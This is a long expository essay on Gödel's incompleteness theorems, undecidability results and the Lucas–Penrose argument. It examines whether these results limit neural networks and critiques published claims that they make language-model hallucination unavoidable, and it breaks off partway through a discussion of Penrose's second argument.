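# Whether Gödel's incompleteness theorems constrain neural networks

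## What do the incompleteness and undecidability theorems say?

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, concern formal systems, which derive sentences from fixed axioms by fixed rules. They show that no consistent system above a certain modest strength can prove or disprove every sentence in its own language, and that none can prove its own consistency. In the following decades Alan Turing, Alfred Tarski, H. G. Rice and Gregory Chaitin proved related limits on what programs can decide and what formal languages can define. Writers on artificial intelligence have long used these theorems to argue that machines must fall short in some way, and have recently applied the argument to neural networks. Whether such an argument works depends on the theorems' hypotheses, which popular versions tend to leave out.

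### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from old ones. The sentences it proves are its theorems. A program must also be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A program can therefore check whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. This makes it possible for a program to list the theorems by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, testing whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of every string that passes. This is an impractical way to do mathematics, but it eventually prints every theorem of the system.

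Logicians call a set computably enumerable when a program can list its members. Decidability is a stronger property: a type of question is decidable when one program always halts with the right yes or no. Listing the members of a set never produces a no, because a sentence missing from the first billion theorems may be the next one or may never appear. If a second program can list everything outside the set, membership is decidable, because one can run both listings side by side and wait for the item to appear in one of them.

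A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A theory (the set of a system's theorems) is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. A sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. An inconsistent system is always complete, because in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

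### Gödel's two theorems

J. Barkley Rosser gave the first theorem its now standard form in 1936. Let F be a formal system, meaning that a program can list its theorems. If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes. The second theorem is that if F is consistent and contains somewhat more arithmetic, then F does not prove the sentence that expresses F's consistency.

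F contains "enough arithmetic" for the first theorem if it contains Robinson arithmetic, or Q, a weak theory with seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and no principle of induction. The theorem also applies to theories about other objects, such as set theory, if Q can be translated into their language. The standard proofs of the second theorem need roughly Q plus induction for statements of the form "there is a number such that ...", where a program can check the part after "such that".

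Computers have checked proofs of both theorems line by line. Natarajan Shankar began this work in 1986, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) carries out both proofs entirely within arithmetic in the proof language Lean. Its hypotheses are close to the ones above. Its first theorem requires only an extremely weak arithmetic, though the main version assumes slightly more than Rosser did, namely that the theory proves no false statement of the "there is a number" kind. Nobody, then, has reason to doubt the theorems, and the disputes are about what they apply to.

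Each of the theorem's hypotheses is necessary. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, complete and contains Q, but no program can list it. O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, points out that the condition on axioms is there precisely to keep the theorem from applying to this set. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. Some interesting theories with too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply are also complete.

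The first theorem concerns proof in one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a misunderstanding to conclude, as people often do, that there are truths nobody can prove. Whatever sentence F leaves open, another system proves it, if only by taking it as an axiom. The new system then has an unprovable sentence of its own, and no program that keeps adding axioms by rule can eliminate all such sentences. The second theorem is also relative to a particular system. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic (Q with full induction) is consistent, using a principle of induction over infinite ordinal numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove.

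### The halting problem

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, showed that David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, which asked for a mechanical test of whether a formula of logic is provable, has no solution. He described his conclusions as "superficially similar" to Gödel's, but the results turned out to be closely related. The connection is easiest to see in the halting theorem, the form of Turing's result that textbooks now prefer. According to this theorem, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and an input and always answer correctly whether that program eventually halts on that input.

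*Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) sets out the proof in a few lines of pseudocode. Suppose there were a program H that, given the text of any program A, always determined correctly whether A halts when it receives its own text as input. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of A and runs H on it. D loops forever if H returns "halts", and halts if H returns "does not halt". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H returns about it. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H does not exist.

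This method is called diagonalisation. It builds an object that differs from the n-th item of a list at the n-th place, so the object is not on the list. Here the list is a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, and each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. D does the opposite of the n-th program at the n-th column. D therefore differs from every row, although a table of all programs should include it.

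The halting programs are still computably enumerable, which means a program can list them. It runs all programs in rotation, a few more steps each round, and reports each one as it stops. No program can list exactly the programs that run forever. Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. Whether one given program halts has a yes or no answer, and a program that simply prints the right answer exists, even if nobody knows which answer is right.

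### From halting to incompleteness

Claims about programs can be translated into claims about arithmetic. The university handout *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* describes how to do this for Turing machines, Turing's idealised computers, in which a finite table of instructions steers a read-write head along an endless tape. For every Turing machine and every input there is a formula, written with symbols for addition, multiplication, comparison and logic, that some number satisfies exactly when the machine accepts the input. The claim that a program halts thus becomes a claim that a whole number with a certain property exists. Gödel had to work out the translation into arithmetic before anyone had defined a program. Oberhoff argues that this was the hard part and calls the incompleteness theorems themselves "mere victory laps".

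Because claims about whether programs halt can be translated into arithmetic, incompleteness follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose F were a sound and complete formal system for arithmetic. We could then find out whether any program halts by listing the theorems of F until either "this program halts" or "this program never halts" appeared. One of them would appear because F is complete, and it would be true because F is sound. This would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such F exists. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) uses the same translation to show that provability is also undecidable, because a program that could tell theorems from non-theorems could also tell which programs halt.

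The short proof has two weaknesses. It assumes soundness, where Rosser needed only consistency, and it does not exhibit a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes. We can repair the second with a program P that takes the text of a program A, searches the theorems of F for "A never halts on its own text", and halts if it finds that theorem. Call the sentence "P never halts on its own text" G. If F proved G, then P, run on its own text, would find the proof and halt. F can verify any finite run step by step, so F would also prove that P halts on its own text, and would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, so P searches forever when run on its own text, and G is true. G is a Gödel sentence for F, an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when F does not prove it.

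If F is sound, it cannot refute G, but if it is merely consistent, it might do so by proving that P halts when in fact P never does. No finite amount of checking would expose the error, since P would still be running at every step. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), which credits this style of proof to Stephen Kleene, shows that every consistent formal system containing Q has a consistent extension that makes this mistake about its own version of P.

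Weakening the assumption to consistency alone takes one more idea, which Scott Aaronson presents in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, noting that Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same argument. It concerns programs that accept, reject or run forever. A guesser is a program that always halts, answers "accepts" for every program that accepts and "rejects" for every program that rejects, and may give either answer for those that run forever. No guesser can exist, even though this leeway makes its task look easier than the halting problem. Given a guesser, one could write a program that takes the text of any program A, uses the guesser to predict what A does when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Run on its own text, this new program would have to halt, and it would accept if and only if it rejected, which is a contradiction.

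But a consistent and complete F would supply a guesser, which would search for a proof or a refutation of "A accepts" and answer accordingly. Completeness guarantees that the search ends. If A accepts or rejects, F can verify the finite run, so a wrong answer would mean a contradiction in F. Hence no consistent F with enough arithmetic is complete, which is Rosser's form of the theorem. According to *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012), the version of the theorem that assumes soundness is equivalent to the existence of a computably enumerable set that is not decidable. Rosser's version is equivalent to the existence of two computably enumerable sets that no decidable set separates, such as the set of programs that accept and the set of programs that reject.

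The second theorem follows from the argument about G, whose first half showed that if F is consistent, then P never halts on its own text. That reasoning is elementary, and a system with the extra induction can carry it out, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". A consistent F does not prove G, so it cannot prove "F is consistent" either. This holds only if the consistency sentence expresses consistency in a standard way. Under Rosser's contrived definition of "provable", which counts a proof only if no refutation comes earlier, F can prove itself "consistent". Even an ordinary proof of F's consistency inside F would not be very reassuring, since an inconsistent F proves everything, including its own consistency.

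BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a Turing machine with 215 states (roughly, 215 rows in its instruction table). The machine goes through the proofs of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. If ZF is also sound, it cannot prove that the machine halts either. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the machine on 21 October 2026. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine of this kind, which had 7,910 states. Mathematicians have also settled how long five-state machines can run before halting, using methods that ZF can reproduce, so ZF first fails to settle such questions somewhere between six and 215 states.

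### Rice, Tarski and Chaitin

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended undecidability from halting to nearly everything one might want to know about what a program does. Take any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. (Rice's own statement was about the set of numbers that a program outputs.)

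A quick proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a test could decide whether any given program has some property. Assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property; otherwise, use the property's absence instead. Let K be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program A halts, we could write a new program that runs A, discards its output, and then behaves like K. If A halts, the new program has the property. If A runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Testing the new program would therefore decide whether A halts, which no test can do for every program.

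Rice's theorem rules out only a general method that works on all programs, and Rice notes that special methods exist for particular functions. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or of a bounded run. For example, one can learn whether a program halts on a given input within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Rice also proves the result for programs that always halt, and observes that it holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. Although these programs always halt, they are hard to analyze because there are infinitely many inputs to check.

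Tarski's undefinability theorem concerns what a language can express, whether or not anyone can compute it. If every sentence of arithmetic is given a code number, some properties of sentences become properties of numbers that arithmetic can define, such as "x is the code of a theorem of F". But no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences, so arithmetic cannot define truth in this way. The proof uses the diagonal lemma, which provides, for any formula A(x), a sentence that is true exactly when A holds of that sentence's own code. If True(x) existed, applying the lemma to "not True(x)" would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. This contradiction, an arithmetical form of the liar paradox, shows that True(x) cannot exist.

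Undefinability is a stronger limitation than undecidability. No program decides halting, but a formula of arithmetic can define it, whereas no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define arithmetical truth but not the truth of its own sentences. Gödel discovered undefinability in 1930, before the incompleteness theorems, while trying to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers. It already implies a form of incompleteness, because arithmetic can define provability in F but not truth, so the sentences provable in F are not exactly the true ones.

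Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, found a different kind of unprovable sentence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of 000101 form a six-million-bit string with low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at every length at least one string has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

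Chaitin's theorem is that a formal system F can prove almost none of the true sentences of the form "the complexity of s is greater than n". If every sentence of this form that F proves is true, then F proves them only when n is less than the length of F's axioms, written as a program, plus a constant that is the same for all systems. The proof uses a program that lists F's theorems until it finds one of this form with n at least N, the program's own length, and then outputs s. The program consists of F's axioms and a fixed set of instructions, so N is the length of the axioms plus a constant. If the search succeeded, a program of length N would output a string that no program of length N or less can output. So the search fails, and F proves no such sentence with n at least N.

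The record of ten million coin tosses is almost certainly a string of very high complexity, but ZF cannot prove this of that particular string, given any sensible programming language for measuring complexity. Chaitin took the theorem to measure how much information a set of axioms contains. That is hard to accept if information means strength, because adding a long, useless axiom raises the bound without making the system mathematically stronger, and the constant changes with the choice of programming language.

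### Theories that escape

Gödel's theorems apply only to systems that include whole numbers with both addition and multiplication, or something equally rich. A weaker system can have exact rules and still be complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition alone, now called Presburger arithmetic, is complete and decidable, and Thoralf Skolem found in 1930 that the theory with multiplication alone is also complete. Presburger arithmetic can express and settle whether a set of linear inequalities has a whole-number solution. But it cannot encode the run of an arbitrary program as a number, so no translation into it captures "this program halts" for every program. A complete system with exact rules is also decidable, because any sentence can be settled by listing the theorems until either it or its negation appears.

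Tarski's more surprising example, from 1948, is the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both addition and multiplication but is still complete and decidable. So is elementary Euclidean geometry. Although the real numbers include the whole numbers, the language of the real-number theory has no formula that singles out the whole numbers among the reals. If it had one, Q could be translated into the theory and Gödel's theorem would apply.

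The equation x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many real solutions but no integer solutions. Tarski's procedure can decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a real solution. No general method can do this for integer solutions, as Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 by completing work of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. For any formal system that contains Q and proves no false "there is a number" statements, some polynomial equation with integer coefficients has no integer solution, but the system can neither prove nor disprove this.

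### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates by arithmetic. In each layer, the computer multiplies a list of numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer, which has its own weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many examples so that the outputs come closer to the desired ones. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the network. A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A separate sampling step picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network takes in only a bounded stretch of text at a time, called its context,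 and the computer stores each weight and intermediate value in a fixed number of bits, often sixteen or fewer. One pass through the network therefore always halts, after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. Because the context is bounded, the network can receive only finitely many different inputs.

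## Can a neural network be described as a formal system?

A trained network comes with weights and a procedure for running them, but not with axioms or rules of inference. To apply Gödel's theorems to it, one must first define what counts as a sentence and what counts as a theorem. One can treat the network's calculation as a proof, the sentences it outputs as a theory, or the whole network as a finite table of inputs and outputs. These interpretations differ in which of Gödel's hypotheses they satisfy, and published arguments often switch between them.

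### The calculation as a proof

For a network N with fixed weights, the claim "N outputs y on input x" is about a finite number of additions, multiplications and comparisons. It translates into a sentence of arithmetic, as claims about halting do, and even Robinson arithmetic (Q) can prove or refute that sentence. If N outputs y, the proof in Q follows the calculation one operation at a time. If N outputs something else, the proof derives the actual output and shows that it differs from y. For a large language model the proof would be extremely long, since one pass involves many billions of multiplications, but every line would be elementary. The same holds for sampled outputs if the random numbers count as part of x.

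Logicians call this fact representability. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026) builds a theory of learning on its general form: if T is a consistent formal system that contains Q, then for every computable function h there is a formula that T proves for the numbers u and v exactly when h(u) = v. T has to be consistent because an inconsistent system would prove that N outputs every possible y.

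So no single output of a network is undecidable. T does have Gödel sentences, but its incompleteness comes from the arithmetic used to describe N, and the same arithmetic could describe a pocket calculator. Q, for example, can prove 5 + 7 = 7 + 5 and every other instance of that pattern, but not that x + y = y + x for all x and y. T may also be unable to prove some general claims, for instance that a program built around N will never produce a certain output however long it runs. Such claims matter to people who try to verify networks, but they are not outputs of N.

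Kim and Kang also distinguish the statement that a program returned y when it received x from the statement that y is the right value of the function the machine was meant to compute. Arithmetic alone can prove the first. If a network puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7, arithmetic can prove that it outputs 0.7, but the true probability depends on the weather. Kim and Kang therefore add a record of observations to arithmetic. This addition yields no new theorems about numbers. They count a machine as having learned a probability only if its estimate converges to the true value and the machine can derive that convergence from the record.

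One can reject that demanding definition of learning and still accept the distinction. Suppose N outputs "yes" when a user asks whether 91 is prime. Q proves that N gives this output, and also proves that 91 is not prime. These theorems do not conflict because the first is only about N's output, so a proof that a network produced an answer is no evidence that the answer is correct.

### The assertions as a theory

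A more natural candidate for a network's theorems is the set of sentences it asserts. To define this set, we need a rule for reading the outputs. We might ask "Is the following true?" about each sentence of arithmetic, and count the sentence as asserted if "yes" is the most probable next token. We might instead require "yes" to have a probability above 0.9, or count every sentence that appears in any output to any prompt. These rules produce very different sets. The last one counts almost every sentence as asserted, since a user can ask a language model to repeat even a false one such as "0 = 1".

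Under any of these rules, a program can list the assertion set by running the network on one prompt after another. A formal system also needs rules for deriving one sentence from another, so a better candidate is the list's logical closure, meaning everything that follows from the list by ordinary logic. But the axioms of a formal system must be decidable, and a set that a program can list may not be decidable.

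William Craig published a way round this in 1953. His method replaces the n-th sentence on the list with n copies of itself, joined by "and". If the third sentence is "7 is prime", the new axiom is "7 is prime and 7 is prime and 7 is prime". This is logically equivalent to the original, but a program can now check whether a given sentence is an axiom. It counts the copies, runs the listing until it reaches the item with that number, and compares that item with the repeated sentence. If a sentence splits into copies in more than one way, the program tries each. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state the result that every set of sentences a program can list has the same consequences as some decidable set. The "yes" rule does not need the trick, because one run of the network tests whether a sentence is in the set. The trick matters for looser rules, such as the one that counts any output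 to any prompt, if we imagine prompts and outputs of unlimited length.

Gödel's requirement of a computable axiom list is therefore met automatically. The requirement of enough arithmetic is also easy to meet, since the closure contains Q if the network outputs "yes" to Q's seven axioms. The remaining requirement is consistency, which is hard to meet for a network that makes mistakes.

Suppose the assertion set contains a million true sentences of arithmetic, including Q's axioms and 7 × 13 = 91, and one false sentence, "91 is prime". The equation implies that 91 is not prime, so the closure contains a contradiction, from which 2 + 2 = 5 can be proved. Since the closure contains "91 is prime", it also contains "91 is prime or 2 + 2 = 5". But 91 is not prime, so 2 + 2 = 5. The same steps prove every other sentence and its negation. Because the closure is inconsistent, it is trivially complete,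 and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

The network's own answers may contain far fewer errors than their closure. Despite its mistake about 91, the network can still output "no" when asked whether 2 + 2 = 5, because nothing in it derives the consequences of its other answers. For the same reason, a network can output "yes" to A and to "A implies B", but "no" to B. No network with a bounded context has an assertion set that is closed under logic, because the closure of even a single sentence A includes "A and A", "A and A and A", and so on, until the sentences no longer fit into the input. The closure describes what an ideal logician would have to accept after accepting everything the network outputs, rather than what the network itself accepts.

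If the network's assertions are consistent and include Q's axioms, then by Rosser's theorem there is a sentence that their deductive closure neither proves nor refutes. The closure contains everything the network asserts, so the network asserts neither that sentence nor its negation. It might output "no" to both, or "I don't know".

The result is stronger if the network answers "yes" or "no" to every sentence of arithmetic, however long, and we count every "no" as asserting the negation. Its assertions together with Q then form a complete theory with a computable axiom list. By Rosser's theorem, that theory is inconsistent. Since Q is true, at least one of the network's answers must be false. This limits any machine that answers every such sentence, but actual networks cannot take in sentences of unlimited length.

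### The network as a finite table

A network has finitely many possible inputs and, once the random numbers are fixed, one output for each, so a finite table could in principle list them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows for the full-length inputs alone. Incompleteness sets no limit on how accurate a finite table can be, whatever its size.

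For any fixed n, there are finitely many sentences of arithmetic with at most n symbols, and each is true or false. So there is a finite table that pairs every one of them with the right answer. A program can store this table and look answers up, and so can a network with enough weights. The correct table exists even if nobody knows which of the possible tables it is.

Such a table can even contain answers that standard mathematics cannot prove, because it does not have to supply proofs. For example, if the set theory ZF is consistent, then Reshetnikov's 215-state machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. A table can still correctly list the sentence "the machine never halts" as true.

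No program can take n and produce the correct table for every n. Such a program would decide the truth of every sentence of arithmetic, and so would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no automatic procedure for training larger and larger networks can produce the correct table at every size unless someone supplies the answers from outside.

Given the number of programs of at most n bits that halt, one can find out which ones do by running them all in rotation until that many have stopped. The rest will never stop. That number takes about n bits to write down, while a table of the answers would have around 2ⁿ entries. But as n grows, the wait exceeds any bound that a program can calculate in advance. A network that makes one pass per question has only a fixed number of steps, so it could not use this method and would have to store the answers in some other form.

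Finite tables also show that a network can correctly answer every question it can take in, even though the logical closure of its answers is an incomplete theory. Suppose a network stores the correct table for all sentences of up to n symbols, where n is large enough to cover Q's axioms. The sentences marked true, together with the negations of those marked false, can serve as the axioms of a theory. This theory has finitely many axioms, contains Q, and is consistent because its axioms are all true. Gödel's theorem therefore applies, and the theory has a Gödel sentence that it cannot settle. Since the table settles every sentence of up to n symbols, the Gödel sentence must be longer than that, which makes it too long for the network to take in.

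Real networks are nowhere near this ideal, for more ordinary reasons. An alphabet of 16 symbols gives about 10²⁴ strings of 20 symbols, and training data cover only a tiny fraction of possible questions. Developers now also run language models as agents, which write to files, call other programs and read the results back in. If that external memory were unlimited, the combined system would be a general-purpose computer rather than a finite table, and the halting problem would apply to it. To apply Gödel's theorem, one would still have to specify which of the system's outputs make up a theory and show that the theory is consistent.

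### Published arguments that language models are incomplete

Computability alone does not make a system incomplete. The decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic (addition without multiplication) is computable, and it settles every sentence of its language. Computability meets the easy condition of Gödel's theorems, a computable list of axioms, but the theorems also require consistency and enough arithmetic. Some writers apply them to networks without examining either requirement. For example, *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), a paper on building expert systems with language models, argues that these models compute only computable functions and "therefore share" the incompleteness of formal systems.

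Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rely much more heavily on the theorems in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of research on hallucination. They define a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable responses to a query, and they use Gödel's theorems to argue that no improvement in models or data can eliminate hallucinations. They call language models "complex formal systems" without specifying the axioms or rules, or checking that the outputs are consistent.

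Li and colleagues' use of the second theorem is the most puzzling. They attribute contradictions in a model's output partly to the fact that a formal system cannot prove its own consistency. But a system can be unable to prove its own consistency without producing contradictions. Peano arithmetic, for example, cannot prove its own consistency, yet Gentzen's proof shows that it is consistent. The theorem's main hypothesis is that the system is consistent, so the theorem does not apply to a model that contradicts itself.

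The survey's argument from the first theorem has a similar gap. The fact that a sentence is unprovable in a system does not imply that a language model will assert it or answer a question about it wrongly. The model might never output the sentence, or might output "I don't know". Li and colleagues also define a consistent language model as one whose every response is acceptable, but then apply a theorem about logical consistency. These arguments do not establish that hallucination is unavoidable, though it may well be for other reasons.

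*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues for limits on what can be done about hallucination, but it offers Gödel's theorems only as "a historical analogy". It explicitly denies that its results are corollaries of his or reduce to them.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) does build the missing formal system. Its symbols are a language model's tokens, and its rules come from greedy decoding, in which the computer always appends the most probable next token. Each context has a rule that rewrites it as the same context plus that token. Because the vocabulary and context length are finite, so is the set of rules. Each rule applies to exactly one string, and Buono notes that the rules together operate "as a lookup table". Deriving a string in this system shows only that the model would write it, not that it follows logically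 from anything.

Buono's main theorem covers systems that are coherent (Buono's word for consistent) and expressive enough to encode statements about their own derivations. Buono concedes that a language model can give contradictory outputs to different prompts, and therefore applies the theorem to one run at a time. This preserves coherence, but a single greedy run derives only longer and longer beginnings of one text, which is far too little to contain arithmetic. Buono also grants that practical models are probably not expressive enough, in which case the theorem "does not apply directly".

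The body of the paper presents a more optimistic view, that neural networks automatically encode arithmetic because they operate on numbers. But calculating with numbers is not the same as proving statements about them. A pocket calculator adds and multiplies, but it can't express statements about all numbers, let alone prove them.

Other steps in the paper fail for reasons that have nothing to do with networks. Buono takes derivability to be decidable on the ground that a program can enumerate all derivations. Enumeration only makes the derivable sentences listable, and in a consistent system with enough arithmetic they are not decidable. (In the lookup table they are, which is one more sign that the table is too weak for the theorem.)

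Buono also gives a version for every finite system "regardless of" its expressive power, and infers that an AI system cannot originate a statement of its own limits. Buono's proof assumes that a finite system cannot contain a representation of itself. But formal systems with finitely many axioms routinely represent themselves using code numbers. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem relies on this to show that a system F proves "if F is consistent, then F does not prove its Gödel sentence", which is a statement of F's own limits.

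As a fallback, Buono pairs the language model with an outside verifier, such as Lean's proof checker, and argues that the pair is expressive enough even if the model alone is not. Lean's logic is incomplete if it is consistent, but that is true with or without a network attached, so the pairing reveals no limit in the network.

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, is more careful about the hypotheses, but assumes that they hold. The paper considers a series of ever larger generative systems, each with an internal theory in the language of arithmetic. Majumdar assumes that each theory is consistent, has a computable list of axioms and contains enough arithmetic. A system solves a sentence if its theory proves or refutes it, so by Rosser's theorem every system in the series leaves some sentence unsolved. Majumdar adds Löb's theorem,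 by which such a theory proves "if A is provable in this theory, then A is true" only for sentences A that it already proves. The theory therefore cannot prove in general that the sentences it proves are true. These conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Majumdar does not identify such a theory in any actual network, so the argument does not show that any actual network has these limits.

Majumdar's argument for the diminishing returns in the title does not use incompleteness. If each system solves everything that the previous one solved, the share of tasks that each step adds must shrink towards zero. This is true of any quantity that only grows and cannot pass 100 per cent, so it does not show how high the total will get. Incompleteness alone could not show that much is lost either, since the unsolved sentences might make up a negligible share of the tasks anyone sets.

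Majumdar's one conclusion about the whole system, as opposed to its internal theory, is that it cannot produce a valid solution to the unsolved sentence. Majumdar reasons that the sentences the theory settles are among the tasks the system solves. But the system may also solve tasks that its theory does not settle. It might output the right answer without a proof, as a finite table can. To rule that out, Majumdar would have to assume that the system answers an arithmetic question only when its theory proves the answer. That assumption fits an automated theorem prover, but a language model can output "yes" or "no" without a proof.

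## Does the Lucas–Penrose argument apply to a machine that learns and makes mistakes?

The best-known argument that Gödel's theorem limits machines compares them with human mathematicians. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can recognise but the machine cannot produce. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument succeeds, no machine can have all the cognitive abilities of a human. That would include any computer running a neural network. But Lucas and Penrose reason about machines that prove theorems, whereas a neural network makes learned guesses, some of which are wrong.

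### The argument in steps

Lucas's version runs as follows.

1. Suppose some machine can produce as true everything that a human mathematician can.
2. A machine has a definite set of starting assumptions and a definite set of operations. Written down as axioms and rules of inference, these form a formal system F, and the sentences that the machine produces as true are F's theorems.
3. F contains arithmetic, because mathematicians know arithmetic, and F is consistent. By Gödel's first theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
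4. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas replies that the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences by rule corresponds to a formal system that has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the defender of machines first names a machine, and the mathematician then finds the sentence that defeats it. In 1950, Turing had called such a win a "petty triumph" over a single machine, since another machine could get the answer right. Lucas answered that the question was whether any one machine could do everything a mind can do, not whether minds or machines were superior.

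Looking back, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, conceded that Turing's halting theorem would have been easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but said that Gödel's theorem gave him "something more". Penrose did use halting. He considered a procedure A that mathematicians follow to show that programs run forever, and that stops only when it has shown this. If A is sound, diagonalisation yields a program that never halts, but A cannot show that it never halts. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore see that this program runs forever. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by a "knowably sound algorithm". This is weaker than Lucas's conclusion, because mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, or they might use an unsound one. Much of *Shadows of the Mind* tries to exclude these possibilities.

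### What the mathematician has to know

Hilary Putnam raised the most familiar objection to step 4 in 1960. Gödel's reasoning proves only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too. Feferman points out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that Peano arithmetic already proves it for any formal system that contains Peano arithmetic. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove.

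Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the system F in Lucas's argument is supposed to reproduce everything a mathematician can do. David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that such a system might be as complex as a brain, and that we have no reason to think we could tell whether it was consistent.

Penrose answered that we could check F piece by piece and see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, because mathematicians do not rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers objected that this works only for tidy systems of axioms and rules. A neural network does not come in that form. Craig's method can convert the network's assertions into a list of axioms, but the procedure that generates the list may be as complicated as the network itself, so inspecting that procedure would not reveal whether the axioms are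 true.

Lucas argued that since the machine is supposed to model us, it is consistent if we are. He thought we could reasonably affirm our own consistency because we resolve to remove any contradiction we find. But people who resolve to remove contradictions may still have some, and Gödel's theorem applies only if there are none.

For the argument to work, even a mathematician who somehow knew that their own reasoning was consistent would also have to know that F described it. Paul Benacerraf made this objection in 1967 and concluded that the argument shows at most that, if we are consistent machines, we cannot establish which machines we are. Chalmers adds that we certainly can't find out by introspection. We might find out through brain research, but then we would be using information from outside F, and we can learn that F is consistent from outside it without contradiction.

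A trained network's developers have its whole program, including every weight. Once they have chosen a rule for reading its outputs, they could in principle write down the Gödel sentence for its assertions. But they would not know whether those assertions were consistent, so they would not know whether the sentence was true.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. If human mathematics were the output of a sound machine, the machine's Gödel sentence would be a truth that no human could ever prove, and that sentence can be rewritten as a claim about such an equation. Gödel favoured the first alternative but did not think his theorem had established it.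 The logician George Boolos doubted that even this either-or claim was clear, because it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

### Penrose's second argument

Chalmers thought that *Shadows of the Mind* contained a better argument, which most reviewers had missed. A mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F captures every method of proof available to humans. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound. F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an axiom, is then sound too. So the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it. But the mathematician has just derived G(F′) from "I am F", and F′ should be able to do the same. This contradiction shows that the mathematician is not F, whatever F may be. The argument avoids Putnam's objection because F's soundness follows from the supposition, so nobody has to inspect F.

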